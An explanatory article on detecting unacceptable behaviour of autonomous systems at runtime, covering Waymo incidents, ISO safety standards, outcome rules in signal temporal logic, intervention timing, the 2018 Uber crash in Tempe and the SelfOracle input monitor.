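# Detecting unacceptable behaviour of autonomous systems in time to intervene when no listed response fits

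## Monitors, catalogues of known situations, and what falls outside them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions with little or no human direction. Examples include driverless taxis, warehouse robots, and software agents that can delete files or send money. The system's makers test it on a list of situations and decide in advance what it should do when particular things go wrong. Sooner or later it meets a situation that isn't on the list, or one for which the listed response is wrong. Runtime monitoring means watching the system while it works, in the hope of stepping in before it does harm.

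A small case of this occurred on Friday 6 November 2026, when a driverless Waymo taxi came up to a line of stopped traffic on Interstate 280. The California Highway Patrol was holding the traffic back to clear debris, a routine manoeuvre called a traffic break. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes how the car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars, paused, and fell back into line once the officers had closed the gap. The police had intervened in time. By 17 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had banned Waymo from California freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents, as Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. In August, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) had already described cars that kept meeting situations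 they "have no script to handle" as the company spread to 15 US cities.

### Listing the dangers

The established engineering approach to danger starts with listing the hazardous events a machine could cause and rating each one. Carmakers do this under ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the ratings as severity (how badly people could get hurt), exposure (how often the vehicle is in a position for the event to happen) and controllability (how well someone could still avert it).

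Engineers then test the system. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes the usual steps: engineers identify a possible weakness, write a scenario in which it would matter, make the scenario concrete enough to run, and judge the vehicle's behaviour against pass or fail criteria. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) produces such scenarios in bulk by combining a layered description of the driving environment with 21 driving behaviours, so that each combination yields a family of tests. Engineers also prescribe responses to the faults they can foresee, such as slowing down and pulling over if the front camera fails. The tested situations, and the foreseen faults with their responses, make up a catalogue.

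Catalogues of known situations help catch many problems, and carmakers need to compile them. But combining conditions with behaviours only produces cases from conditions that somebody thought to include, and testers can at best estimate how much the catalogue leaves out.

A catalogue also holds only for certain conditions. The operational design domain is the makers' statement of the roads, weather, tasks or permissions for which they intend the system. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain that every safety claim about a system depends on this domain and does not hold outside it. They describe three nested regions: the whole world (W), the operational design domain (C) within it, and, within that, the part of the domain that a machine-learned model actually covers (M). Their example is a traffic-sign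 detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside C. A rare European sign, with only a few images in the training data, lies inside C but outside M. M also has gaps, such as a sign that the model failed to learn because of how its makers tuned the training. A car can therefore be well inside its operational design domain and still face something that its model cannot handle. Researchers call data out-of-distribution when they differ from the training data by some chosen measure.

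### Monitors, fallbacks and false alarms

Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, says in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) that autonomous systems are valuable because they can respond to situations nobody anticipated, but that this ability also makes it hard to have confidence in them. Checks before deployment may not be enough, so assurance may have to continue during use.

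A monitor is a component, separate from the one that chooses the actions, that watches the running system and can raise an alarm. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists "safety kernel", "safety bag" and "emergency layer" among its other names, and notes that designers keep monitors simple so that they are reliable. The paper gives the example of a mobile robot in an industrial setting. Hazard analysis first produces an objective in ordinary language, such as that the robot must not collide with a human. The designer turns this into a condition that the monitor can compute, by comparing the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser senses. A robot moving at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is 1 metre at 2 metres per second with braking of 2 metres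 per second squared. The alarm has to come before the measured distance shrinks to that value. The rule does not depend on what the obstacle is, so it works equally well for an object that no catalogue contains.

The usual response to an alarm is a fallback, a simpler behaviour that the makers prepare in advance and that takes over from the normal one. For a driverless vehicle, the fallback typically ends in a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stopped state. The term is misleading because the risk depends a good deal on where the car stops. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars appeared to stop in intersections and active travel lanes. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith cited the episode in support of his long-running proposal to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

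False alarms, which sound when nobody needed to intervene, make a system less useful. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of emergency braking in a car. The car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for another moving vehicle, and a laser alone cannot distinguish the two. A monitor that stopped the car for every object would prevent some collisions but make the car much less useful.

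Rudimentary monitors long predate driverless cars. Hardware engineers use watchdog timers, which restart a machine when its program stops sending a regular signal. In software, the field took the name "runtime verification" from a workshop in 2001. Klaus Havelund and Grigore Rosu, working at NASA's Ames Research Center, proposed a tool that checked single runs of Java programs against rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. A typical rule requires a program to confirm that a list has another item before fetching one. Checking one run is far easier than proving a program correct in all possible runs, but it covers only the runs that happen. Control engineers tied the alarm to a response. In their Simplex architecture, a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complex one when the alarm is raised.

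All of this relied on reliable information about the current state. A monitor can observe directly whether a program has made a certain call, and a laser measures distance directly. Ferreira and colleagues point out that traditional safety monitors often assumed the output of perception was correct. That assumption is no longer reasonable when a neural network produces the output, because a network can be wrong with high confidence. Much of the research on monitoring neural networks has therefore focused on detecting inputs unlike the training data.

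### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but a car can be dangerous even when every part works. A second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses that danger. It defines its subject as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which means that either the makers specified the wrong behaviour or the system performs too poorly to deliver the right one. The standard classifies scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous.

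| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2 | Area 1 |
| Unknown | Area 3 | Area 4 |

Much of a safety team's work consists of moving scenarios between the areas of this table. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how to do this in simulation, using a framework that generates awkward layouts, with clutter or narrow passages, for a navigation system. When the system crosses a safety boundary in one of these layouts, the engineers have found a scenario from area 3. It moves to area 2 once they have recorded it, and to area 1 once they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

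Some unknown hazards always remain. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard requires makers to show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets an acceptance criterion, and to set up field monitoring once the vehicles are in operation. Field monitoring can run for weeks and involve committees, incident reviews and new software, but a monitor meant to prevent the harm has to work during the incident, often within seconds.

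Detection in time to intervene concerns area 3, the unknown and hazardous scenarios. Area 4, the unknown but harmless scenarios, also matters because a monitor that responds to everything unknown will raise false alarms there.

### Three kinds of unprecedented situation

A situation is unprecedented if it matches no entry in the catalogue, or if it matches an entry whose prescribed response is wrong for it. Which monitors could detect such a situation depends on where the problem lies.

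The simplest kind is an input never seen before. Ferreira and colleagues describe a model that learned to label street scenes from Cityscapes, a collection of images with no category for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the model cannot label it correctly because it has no label for dogs. Lit fireworks on the road may be an example from real traffic. On the Fourth of July weekend in 2026, at least two Waymos drove over some, and one caught fire, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Waymo reported no injuries or damage. The example is uncertain because it is unclear how the cars' software classified the fireworks.

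Familiar elements can also combine in a new way. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an overturned truck. The model has learned trucks and roads, but not a truck lying on its side across a road. Waymo's trouble with roadworks looks similar. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered freeway lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, attributes this to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Cones, lanes and freeway traffic are all ordinary for a driverless car, but at least on the first explanation, the software weighed them wrongly against each other.

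More incidents followed each of Waymo's repairs to its catalogue. Waymo had already restricted freeway driving in April, after six events in Phoenix in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, and had made changes before the May events. It then restricted freeway driving again, began sending out new software on 16 June and started to resume freeway service on 25 June. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November, and a few days later three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. Each repair may well have worked for the arrangements that the engineers had seen.

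In the remaining kind of case, the system recognises the situation, but the listed response does harm. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected potentially untraversable water and proceeded at reduced speed. Slowing down is sensible for a puddle, but it does not keep a car out of water it cannot cross. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude conditions with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads.

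NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes another such case, in which Waymos that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights moved off before the lights were turned off. The same passage mentions features Waymo had designed to avoid impeding buses, so a rule that helps in ordinary traffic may have contributed to the dangerous behaviour.

A response can be right for one car and harmful for a fleet. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account of the San Francisco power cut. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop and occasionally request a confirmation check first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog that could not have been detected from any single intersection, and the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

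### Why an unfamiliarity score misses the flooded road

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs gives each input x a score s(x), which measures how far x lies from the training data, and raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. This rule does not depend on the action the system has chosen. Suppose two cars face the same flooded lane and receive identical inputs, but one stops while the other drives on slowly. Their scores are the same, so the monitor raises an alarm for both cars or for neither, although only one needs an intervention.

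Lowering the threshold τ does not help. If the training data contain plenty of floods, a flooded road scores about as low as a dry one, so a threshold low enough to flag the flooded road will also flag the dry one. Better training data can make this worse, since more pictures of floods lower a flood's score without changing how the car responds to it. Some floods will still be rare enough to score high, but the monitor catches them only because they are rare, and it may fire just as readily at a harmless dusting of snow.

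Ferreira and colleagues note that unfamiliar data are not always dangerous and familiar data are not always safe. They recommend judging monitors by how well they detect incorrect predictions rather than unfamiliar data. This is a better standard, but a monitor that met it would still miss the flooded road, where the prediction was correct and the action was wrong. In a new combination of familiar objects, each object may score as ordinary on its own, but a measure of the whole scene has some chance of detecting the unusual arrangement. To catch a harmful response, a monitor has to evaluate the action and its consequences, as the robot's braking rule does in a very simple way.

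### The decisions in order

Designing a monitor for unprecedented situations takes a series of decisions, each of which constrains the later ones. Designers first have to decide which outcome is unacceptable and how late an intervention can still prevent it. They then choose whether to watch the inputs, the system's behaviour, or a forecast of what its next actions will cause, and set an alarm threshold that balances missed dangers against false alarms. They also need an intervention that works without a diagnosis, since there may be no time to find out what went wrong. For a software agent about to make a payment or delete a database, this usually means blocking the action before it runs. If a person will take part, the designers must decide what that person sees and how long they have to respond. Finally, they have to test the whole arrangement on situations they did not foresee.

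## Defining the unacceptable outcome and the time left to prevent it

A monitor can detect unacceptable behaviour only if somebody has defined what is unacceptable. Designers can define it by outcome, such as coming within 2 metres of a person. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever the system is heading for that outcome, whatever the cause. A list of causes, such as a failed camera or a wrong map, would cover only those the designers had thought of.

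### Naming the outcome instead of the cause

Spacecraft engineers have a developed version of this approach. NASA (2012), in a draft handbook on fault management, advises them to provide a system-wide "safety net" for situations that their failure analysis missed, and to base it mainly on the functions that the spacecraft has to preserve. It also advises against writing one requirement for each fault they have identified. The handbook treats "safing", which means giving up some of the mission's goals to protect the craft, in the same way. Safing has to work after a loss of power or orientation, "even when faults cannot be hypothesized to cause these situations".

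There are also fewer outcomes than causes. *Fault Management Metrics*, by Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues, gives the example of a satellite that turns too slowly. The cause may be a stuck valve, a valve that has lost power, or debris blocking a propellant line, but a single check on the rate of rotation detects all of these, and would also detect a cause that nobody had listed. Engineers on NASA's Space Launch System, a heavy rocket, identified over 16,000 ways for something to fail. They reduced these to about 1,300 scenarios that could lose the mission, and then to over 100 cases for separate analysis.

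Johnson and colleagues also distinguish unacceptable behaviour from behaviour that is merely unexpected. An unfamiliarity score measures how unexpected behaviour is, and an outcome rule is meant to identify unacceptable behaviour.

Safety standards have moved in a similar direction. In a report for Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe a trend towards outcome-based assurance for new technologies, with examples from space, aviation and driverless vehicles. Under this approach, a standard sets high-level objectives and leaves makers to show how they meet them.

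For a monitor, the outcome has to become a limit on something measurable. The numbers in these examples are only illustrative.

| Outcome to prevent | Possible rule | What the monitor has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Stay at least 2 m from every obstacle | Distance |
| Crushing someone | Never press on anything with more than 100 newtons | Contact force |
| Hitting someone at speed | Move at less than 0.25 m/s when a person is within 2 m | Speed, and distance to people |
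| Permanent loss of data | Never delete a file that has no backup | Whether a current backup exists |
| Misuse of authority | Never pay more than $500 without the account holder's approval | The amount, and who approved it |

None of these rules mentions why the system might break it. The payment rule applies whether the agent misread an invoice or a fraudster tricked it.

The right-hand column matters as much as the rule, because a monitor can only enforce a limit on something it can measure early enough. A force sensor, for example, gives no warning until contact has begun. A robot with a force limit therefore usually also needs a limit on its speed near people.

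### Signal temporal logic and the robustness score

"Stay at least 2 m away" is still slightly vague, since it doesn't specify for how long, or whether 2.1 m is better than 10 m. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation that removes this vagueness. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) use it in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* to define what their monitor should prevent.

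An STL formula starts from a quantity that has to stay positive, such as the distance d minus 2 metres. Engineers can join such conditions with "and" and "not", and can add operators for time. "Always", written □, requires a condition to hold throughout an interval. "Eventually", written ◇, requires it to hold at least once. "Until" requires one condition to hold up to the moment when another does. The rule that a robot must stay more than 2 m from every obstacle for the next 5 seconds becomes

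φ = □[0,5] (d(t) − 2 > 0).

The robustness score, ρ, measures how well the system satisfies the formula. For an "always" rule it is the smallest margin in the interval, so here

ρ = (the smallest d(t) from t = 0 to t = 5) − 2.

Suppose the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle, measured once a second, is 6.0, 4.1, 2.7, 2.4, 3.2 and 5.0 m. The smallest distance is 2.4 m, so the score is 0.4 m and the robot has kept the rule. If the closest approach had been 1.7 m, the score would have been −0.3 m. Zero is the boundary, and Lin and colleagues count only positive scores as satisfying a formula.

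The score for "and" is the smaller of the two margins, and the score for "or" is the larger. The score for "eventually" is the largest margin in the interval. Conditional rules can be scored by rewriting them with "or". The rule about speed near people is equivalent to "either the distance is more than 2 m or the speed is less than 0.25 m/s", so its score at any moment is the larger of d − 2 and 0.25 − v. A robot that moves past someone at 0.2 m/s, 1.5 m away, scores 0.05 and satisfies the rule.

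That last score compares metres with metres per second, so a system could have a small score either because it is close to a serious violation or just because the designers chose large units for one of the quantities. Dividing each margin by its own limit is a simple remedy.

Lin and colleagues tested whether the score tracks safety better than familiarity does. They used the cart-pole problem, a standard exercise in which a controller pushes a cart left and right to balance a pole on it. The rule required the pole to stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 time steps. They trained a small neural network to do this, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass, and ran 100 simulations for each setting.

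The changes often made the cart's movements very unlike those in training, while the robustness score stayed high. The network coped on average with different pole masses, for instance, but tended to do worse as gravity increased. A monitor for unfamiliarity would have raised many false alarms in the settings where the network coped. The experiment shows that unfamiliar movements and high robustness can occur together even in cart-pole, a toy problem with four measured quantities, but it doesn't show how often this happens on a road.

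The score is harder to use live, because the interval in an "always" rule normally extends into the future. At t = 0, the distance at t = 3 is unknown. A monitor that waits for the measurements will compute a negative score only once the robot has broken the rule. To warn in time, a monitor has to raise the alarm while the measured margin is still positive, or forecast the distances and score the forecast.

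### What outcome rules miss, and what they wrongly forbid

An outcome rule can catch a harm whatever its cause, but only if the designers listed that harm. If the designers of a delivery robot limit its speed and distance but forget about fire exits, the robot can block one while staying well within both limits. A rule for a single machine can also miss harm that a fleet causes collectively, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut.

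A rule also depends on correct measurements. Lin and colleagues assume that their monitor has error-free knowledge of the map, the system's state and the obstacles, which lets them study monitoring separately from perception. Real vehicles don't have such knowledge, and a pedestrian whom the sensors miss does not lower the robustness score. Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety Shell*, propose running several driving systems in parallel and switching between them when one plans something dangerous. They point out that even a provably safe path is safe only with respect to the objects the car has observed and the movements it has predicted.

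A fixed limit can be too loose in some situations and too strict in others. Two metres is ample for a slow robot but far too little for a car at 20 m/s. The same limit would stop that car from passing a parked van in a narrow street and a hospital robot from handing anything to a nurse. The rule against deleting files without a backup would stop a software agent from clearing temporary files, which usually have no backup. Hanselaar and colleagues note that the only way to ensure that a vehicle never has an accident is to keep it out of traffic.

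Some rules for driverless cars therefore make the required distance depend on the speeds of both vehicles and on how hard each can presumably accelerate. One such set of rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, ensures safety if all vehicles follow it. Hanselaar and colleagues think all vehicles are unlikely ever to do so while people are also driving.

Their own alternative is to limit risk instead of distance. For each moment in the near future, the software estimates the probability P of every adverse event it considers, multiplies it by the severity S of that event, and adds up the results:

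R = Σ P × S.

The events can include losing control or leaving the lane, as well as collisions. This permits a slow, close pass but forbids a fast one. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is too much. In their simulations the threshold was 0.25, which they describe as approximating the experimenter's subjective feeling of unreasonable risk. That is reasonable for comparing designs in a simulator, but a regulator would surely want a better justification for a car on the road.

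Outcome rules must also apply to the intervention. Hanselaar and colleagues give stopping in a motorway lane and on a railway crossing as examples of unsafe stops. Pulling over can also do harm. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while leaving the traffic lane after a collision.

Despite these limits, a rule such as "never enter water too deep to cross" would have applied to the flooded road that an unfamiliarity score misses. The hard part is then measuring the depth. If the car cannot do that, the cautious choice is to treat the water as too deep, even though the car will then stop for some harmless puddles.

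### The time condition

Even a perfect rule is useless if the alarm comes too late. Suppose the clock starts when the dangerous behaviour begins. The intervention then works only if

detection delay + decision time + time to take effect < time to harm.

The detection delay ends with the alarm. The decision time covers choosing and ordering an intervention, which may take software a few milliseconds and a person much longer. The time to take effect includes any delay in the machinery, such as pressure building up in the brakes, and the manoeuvre that follows. The last intervention time is the latest moment at which the intervention can begin and still prevent the harm. It equals the time to harm minus the time to take effect. The same condition applies to a software agent, but counting the agent's steps is usually more natural than counting seconds.

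Each intervention has its own last intervention time, so one situation can have several. For example, gentle braking has to start earlier than hard braking. Hanselaar and colleagues calculate how much earlier by dividing the difference between the two braking distances by the speed. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 3.5 m/s² has to start braking about 1.6 seconds before one that brakes at 8 m/s². Designers can use this time difference to prepare a mild response for an early, uncertain alarm and keep the harsh one for later.

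All four times vary from case to case. Johnson and colleagues describe the failure and the response as a race, and measure a response by the probability that it finishes before the failure does. Its time includes detection, diagnosis and decision. An average time can therefore mislead. A monitor that normally raises the alarm in half a second, but sometimes takes two seconds, may fail in the confusing situations its designers built it to handle.

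According to NASA's guidance on software for hazardous systems, engineers cannot detect or isolate every catastrophic fault in time. For the faults they cannot catch, the remaining options are to prevent the dangerous state from arising or to allow more time to intervene from the start.

### How engineers measure the time available

Carmakers already work with a time limit of this kind, the fault tolerant time interval, which ISO 26262 defines as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. A car's safety mechanisms have to detect the fault and react to it within that interval. The standard also requires engineers to divide the interval appropriately, but according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), it gives very little guidance on how.

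In *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024) explain that engineers can definitively record when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event starts, which marks the end of the interval. The paper proposes a hazard measure from 0 to 100, based on factors such as proximity, relative speed, visibility and road condition. Engineers introduce a fault in a test or simulation and time how long the measure takes to cross a chosen threshold. The shortest time for each hazard becomes its fault tolerant time interval.

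This is more objective, although people still choose the threshold. The method also takes its driving situations from a catalogue, so it finds only the shortest time among those listed, and an unprecedented situation may leave less time.

A larger problem is that the fault tolerant time interval starts with a fault, so it has no starting point in the many dangerous situations that don't involve one. Hanselaar and colleagues cite a study of test drives in which automated driving disengaged. It attributed only 14% of the disengagements to faults, and 69% to functional insufficiencies, the subject of ISO 21448.

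NASA engineers use a broader idea, the time to criticality. Johnson and colleagues relate it to forecasts of how long a component will remain useful, from which engineers can work out how much time they have to prevent a failure or reduce its effects. Everything from detection to response has to fit within that time. Because the time ends when a goal is lost, such as keeping a crew alive, the idea also applies fairly easily to systems in which nothing has broken.

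Hanselaar and colleagues' "last safe intervention time" is the most useful of these measures for a live monitor, because the car calculates it afresh for whatever situation it is in. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The software predicts the risk along the car's planned path and finds the first moment at which it reaches the threshold for unreasonable risk.
2. For each earlier moment θ, it constructs a combined path that follows the plan until θ and then switches to an emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking.
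3. It recalculates the risk along each combined path, using the view of the surroundings from every driving system on board.
4. The latest θ that keeps the risk below the threshold throughout is the last safe intervention time.

The value is zero if no emergency manoeuvre would avoid the risk, and infinite if the plan involves no unreasonable risk.

The software repeats the calculation each time the sensors update, typically every 0.05 to 0.2 seconds. Hanselaar and colleagues suggest treating a path as safe enough when at least 1.5 seconds remain, and switching to the emergency manoeuvre when only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds remain, to allow for delays in the car's machinery. Between the two thresholds, the car can wait in case the danger is a false alarm, or switch to another driving system with a safer plan.

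The method needs a reasonable prediction, but not a fault, a diagnosis or a catalogue entry. If every driving system on board misses an object, the value stays at infinity.

### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance D. The car can brake at a constant rate a, after a delay b before the brakes act. As with the robot's braking rule, the car needs v²/(2a) to stop, and it covers a further v × b during the delay. Whatever distance remains is available for detection and decision. Dividing it by the speed gives the time available:

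t = D/v − v/(2a) − b.

Take an obstacle 30 m ahead, braking of 7 m/s² and a brake delay of 0.3 seconds.

| Speed | Distance covered during the brake delay | Braking distance | Time left for detection and decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (22 mph) | 3.0 m | 7.1 m | 2.0 s |
| 13.4 m/s (30 mph) | 4.0 m | 12.8 m | 1.0 s |
| 18.5 m/s (41 mph) | 5.6 m | 24.4 m | 0 s |
| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 6.0 m | 28.6 m | None: the car needs 34.6 m |

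At 13.4 m/s, the car needs about 17 m to stop and has about 13 m to spare, which it covers in one second. At 20 m/s, the obstacle is already too close when it appears, so even a detector that raised the alarm instantly would be too late to prevent the collision.

Slowing down gives the monitor more time to detect a problem, because the car takes longer to reach the obstacle and needs less time to stop. Going from 13.4 to 10 m/s cuts the speed by a quarter but doubles the time available for detection. Slowing down is therefore a good first response to an alarm that might be false, as the monitor has longer to check it.

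The time available is also sensitive to braking and to how far from the obstacle the car must stop. If a wet road halves the braking to 3.5 m/s², the time available at 13.4 m/s falls from one second to about 0.02 seconds. If the car has to stop 2 m short of the obstacle, as in the STL example, the available distance falls to 28 m and the time to about 0.8 seconds.

When only one second is left to intervene, a monitor that receives new data every 0.1 seconds gets about ten readings. Requiring five in a row to indicate danger before it raises an alarm would reduce false alarms but take about half of that second. A person who has to notice the danger and then brake could easily need the whole second.

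Braking can still reduce harm after the last intervention time has passed. A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes immediately when it is 30 m from an obstacle still hits it, but at about 8 m/s. The harm from a collision depends heavily on speed, so designers need a rule for reducing harm as well as one for preventing it.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel. In its report, the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the final seconds before the crash.

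The car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. For most of that time, the software did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
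| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The changes of label were so damaging because each one made the software stop using the object's earlier positions. The software predicted movement by combining those positions with a typical goal for that kind of object, such as travelling along the lane for a vehicle. An object labelled "other" had no goal either, so the software treated it as stationary. The sensors had tracked the woman as she walked across the road, but the software kept discarding the earlier positions that would have shown she was crossing.

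The system never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB explains that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians, meaning people who cross outside a crosswalk. This was not an unusual case. The brick paving on the median beside the crash site looked like a path, although signs told people not to cross there. The car was on an approved test route that Uber's test fleet had driven about 50,000 times.

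The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact and then, by design, took no action for one second. Uber had introduced this "action suppression" because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The pause was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the operator received no alert when it began. In the braking example at 13.4 m/s, a pause of this length would use up all the time available.

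When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It did not brake hard because it was designed to do so in an emergency only if that could prevent the collision entirely. The operator, who had been looking down for most of the last 6 seconds, began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. It listed failings at Uber among the contributing causes.

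The time condition makes it possible to estimate when the software needed to act. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could build up, so reaching the full rate took 1.4 seconds. Under those limits, a car at 20 m/s needs roughly 42 m to stop. The car was that far from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the collision, so braking had to begin by then, or earlier if the brakes had any delay. The software therefore had about 3.4 seconds from first detection to recognise the danger, but it took 4.4 seconds. The last intervention time for a full stop within Uber's limits had already passed when the pause began.

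Full braking from the moment of recognition would still have cut the impact speed to roughly 20 mph. This figure assumes a brake delay of 0.3 seconds and an average deceleration of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², which the local police estimated the car could achieve on that road. It ignores the woman's movement.

Volvo simulated how the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which was inactive while Uber's system was driving, would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. It would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Calculating the last time to intervene as if the car must stop completely can therefore give too early a time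 when the obstacle is moving out of the way. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the factory system's performance.

The other measures of available time would have helped little without a better prediction. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so there was no reported fault from which to measure a fault tolerant time interval. The last safe intervention time, calculated from Uber's own predictions, would have stayed at infinity for most of the approach because the software predicted that the woman would stay out of the car's way. An independent monitor that tracked positions without labels would have had a much better chance, provided it projected her movement forward instead of waiting for her to enter the lane.

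Uber made similar changes to its own software. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records that the company removed the one-second pause, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the newer software. It reported that the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before it. That is a large improvement, but the engineers knew about this crash when they changed the software, so the result is weak evidence of how well a system would handle the next situation its design leaves out.

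Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the pause, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. With an obstacle 30 m ahead and the brakes from the earlier example, a car has about 1.6 seconds to detect the obstacle and decide what to do at 25 mph, and no time at 45 mph.

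## Detecting abnormal inputs and abnormal behaviour

A monitor can raise a useful alarm without recognising the situation by comparing current operation with records of normal operation. Some monitors compare inputs, and raise an alarm when a camera image looks unlike the training data. Others compare actions, and raise an alarm when the system behaves differently than in successful runs. Both kinds need little more than records of ordinary runs, which developers usually have already, and can work without a list of dangers or the exact measurements that an outcome rule depends on.

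The cart-pole experiment showed that an input monitor can raise false alarms in strange but harmless conditions. An action monitor is more likely to miss a system that is confidently doing the wrong thing.

### SelfOracle: from a camera image to an alarm

SelfOracle is an early input monitor that Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested on simulated cars. A neural network steered each car directly from camera images. SelfOracle received the same images but had no access to the steering. It works as follows:

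1. Developers record camera images during normal driving.
2. They train an autoencoder on the images. This is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from the code. It becomes good at rebuilding the kinds of image it practised on, and usually does worse on others.
3. They calculate a reconstruction error for each image, which is the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version over all pixels and colours.
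4. They fit a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε and set the threshold θ so that a proportion ε of the fitted curve lies above it.
5. On the road, the monitor averages the errors of the last few images, so that a single odd frame has little effect. It raises an alarm when the average exceeds θ.

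The threshold for a false-alarm rate ε on normal images is θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε), where F is the cumulative distribution of the fitted curve. In one of the paper's examples, the curve has a shape parameter of 15 and a rate parameter of 392, so the average error is 15/392, or about 0.038. A false-alarm rate of 5% gives a threshold of about 0.056, and a rate of 1% raises it to about 0.065.

In the experiment, three steering networks each drove three tracks in eight conditions: normal sunshine, a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-night cycle combined with each type of weather. Each of the 72 simulations lasted two laps, at up to 30 mph. The steering networks and the autoencoders had been trained only on driving in normal conditions. The car failed if it hit something or left the road, and an alarm counted only if it came during a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds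 before the failure.

The version with the highest detection rate predicted 405 of 526 failures (77%) at the looser setting, which had a false-alarm rate of 4.6% in normal driving. These figures come from the paper's detailed results, but its introduction reports the 77% alongside a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Chosen rate ε | Failures anticipated | False alarms in normal driving | False alarms in changed weather or light |
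|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

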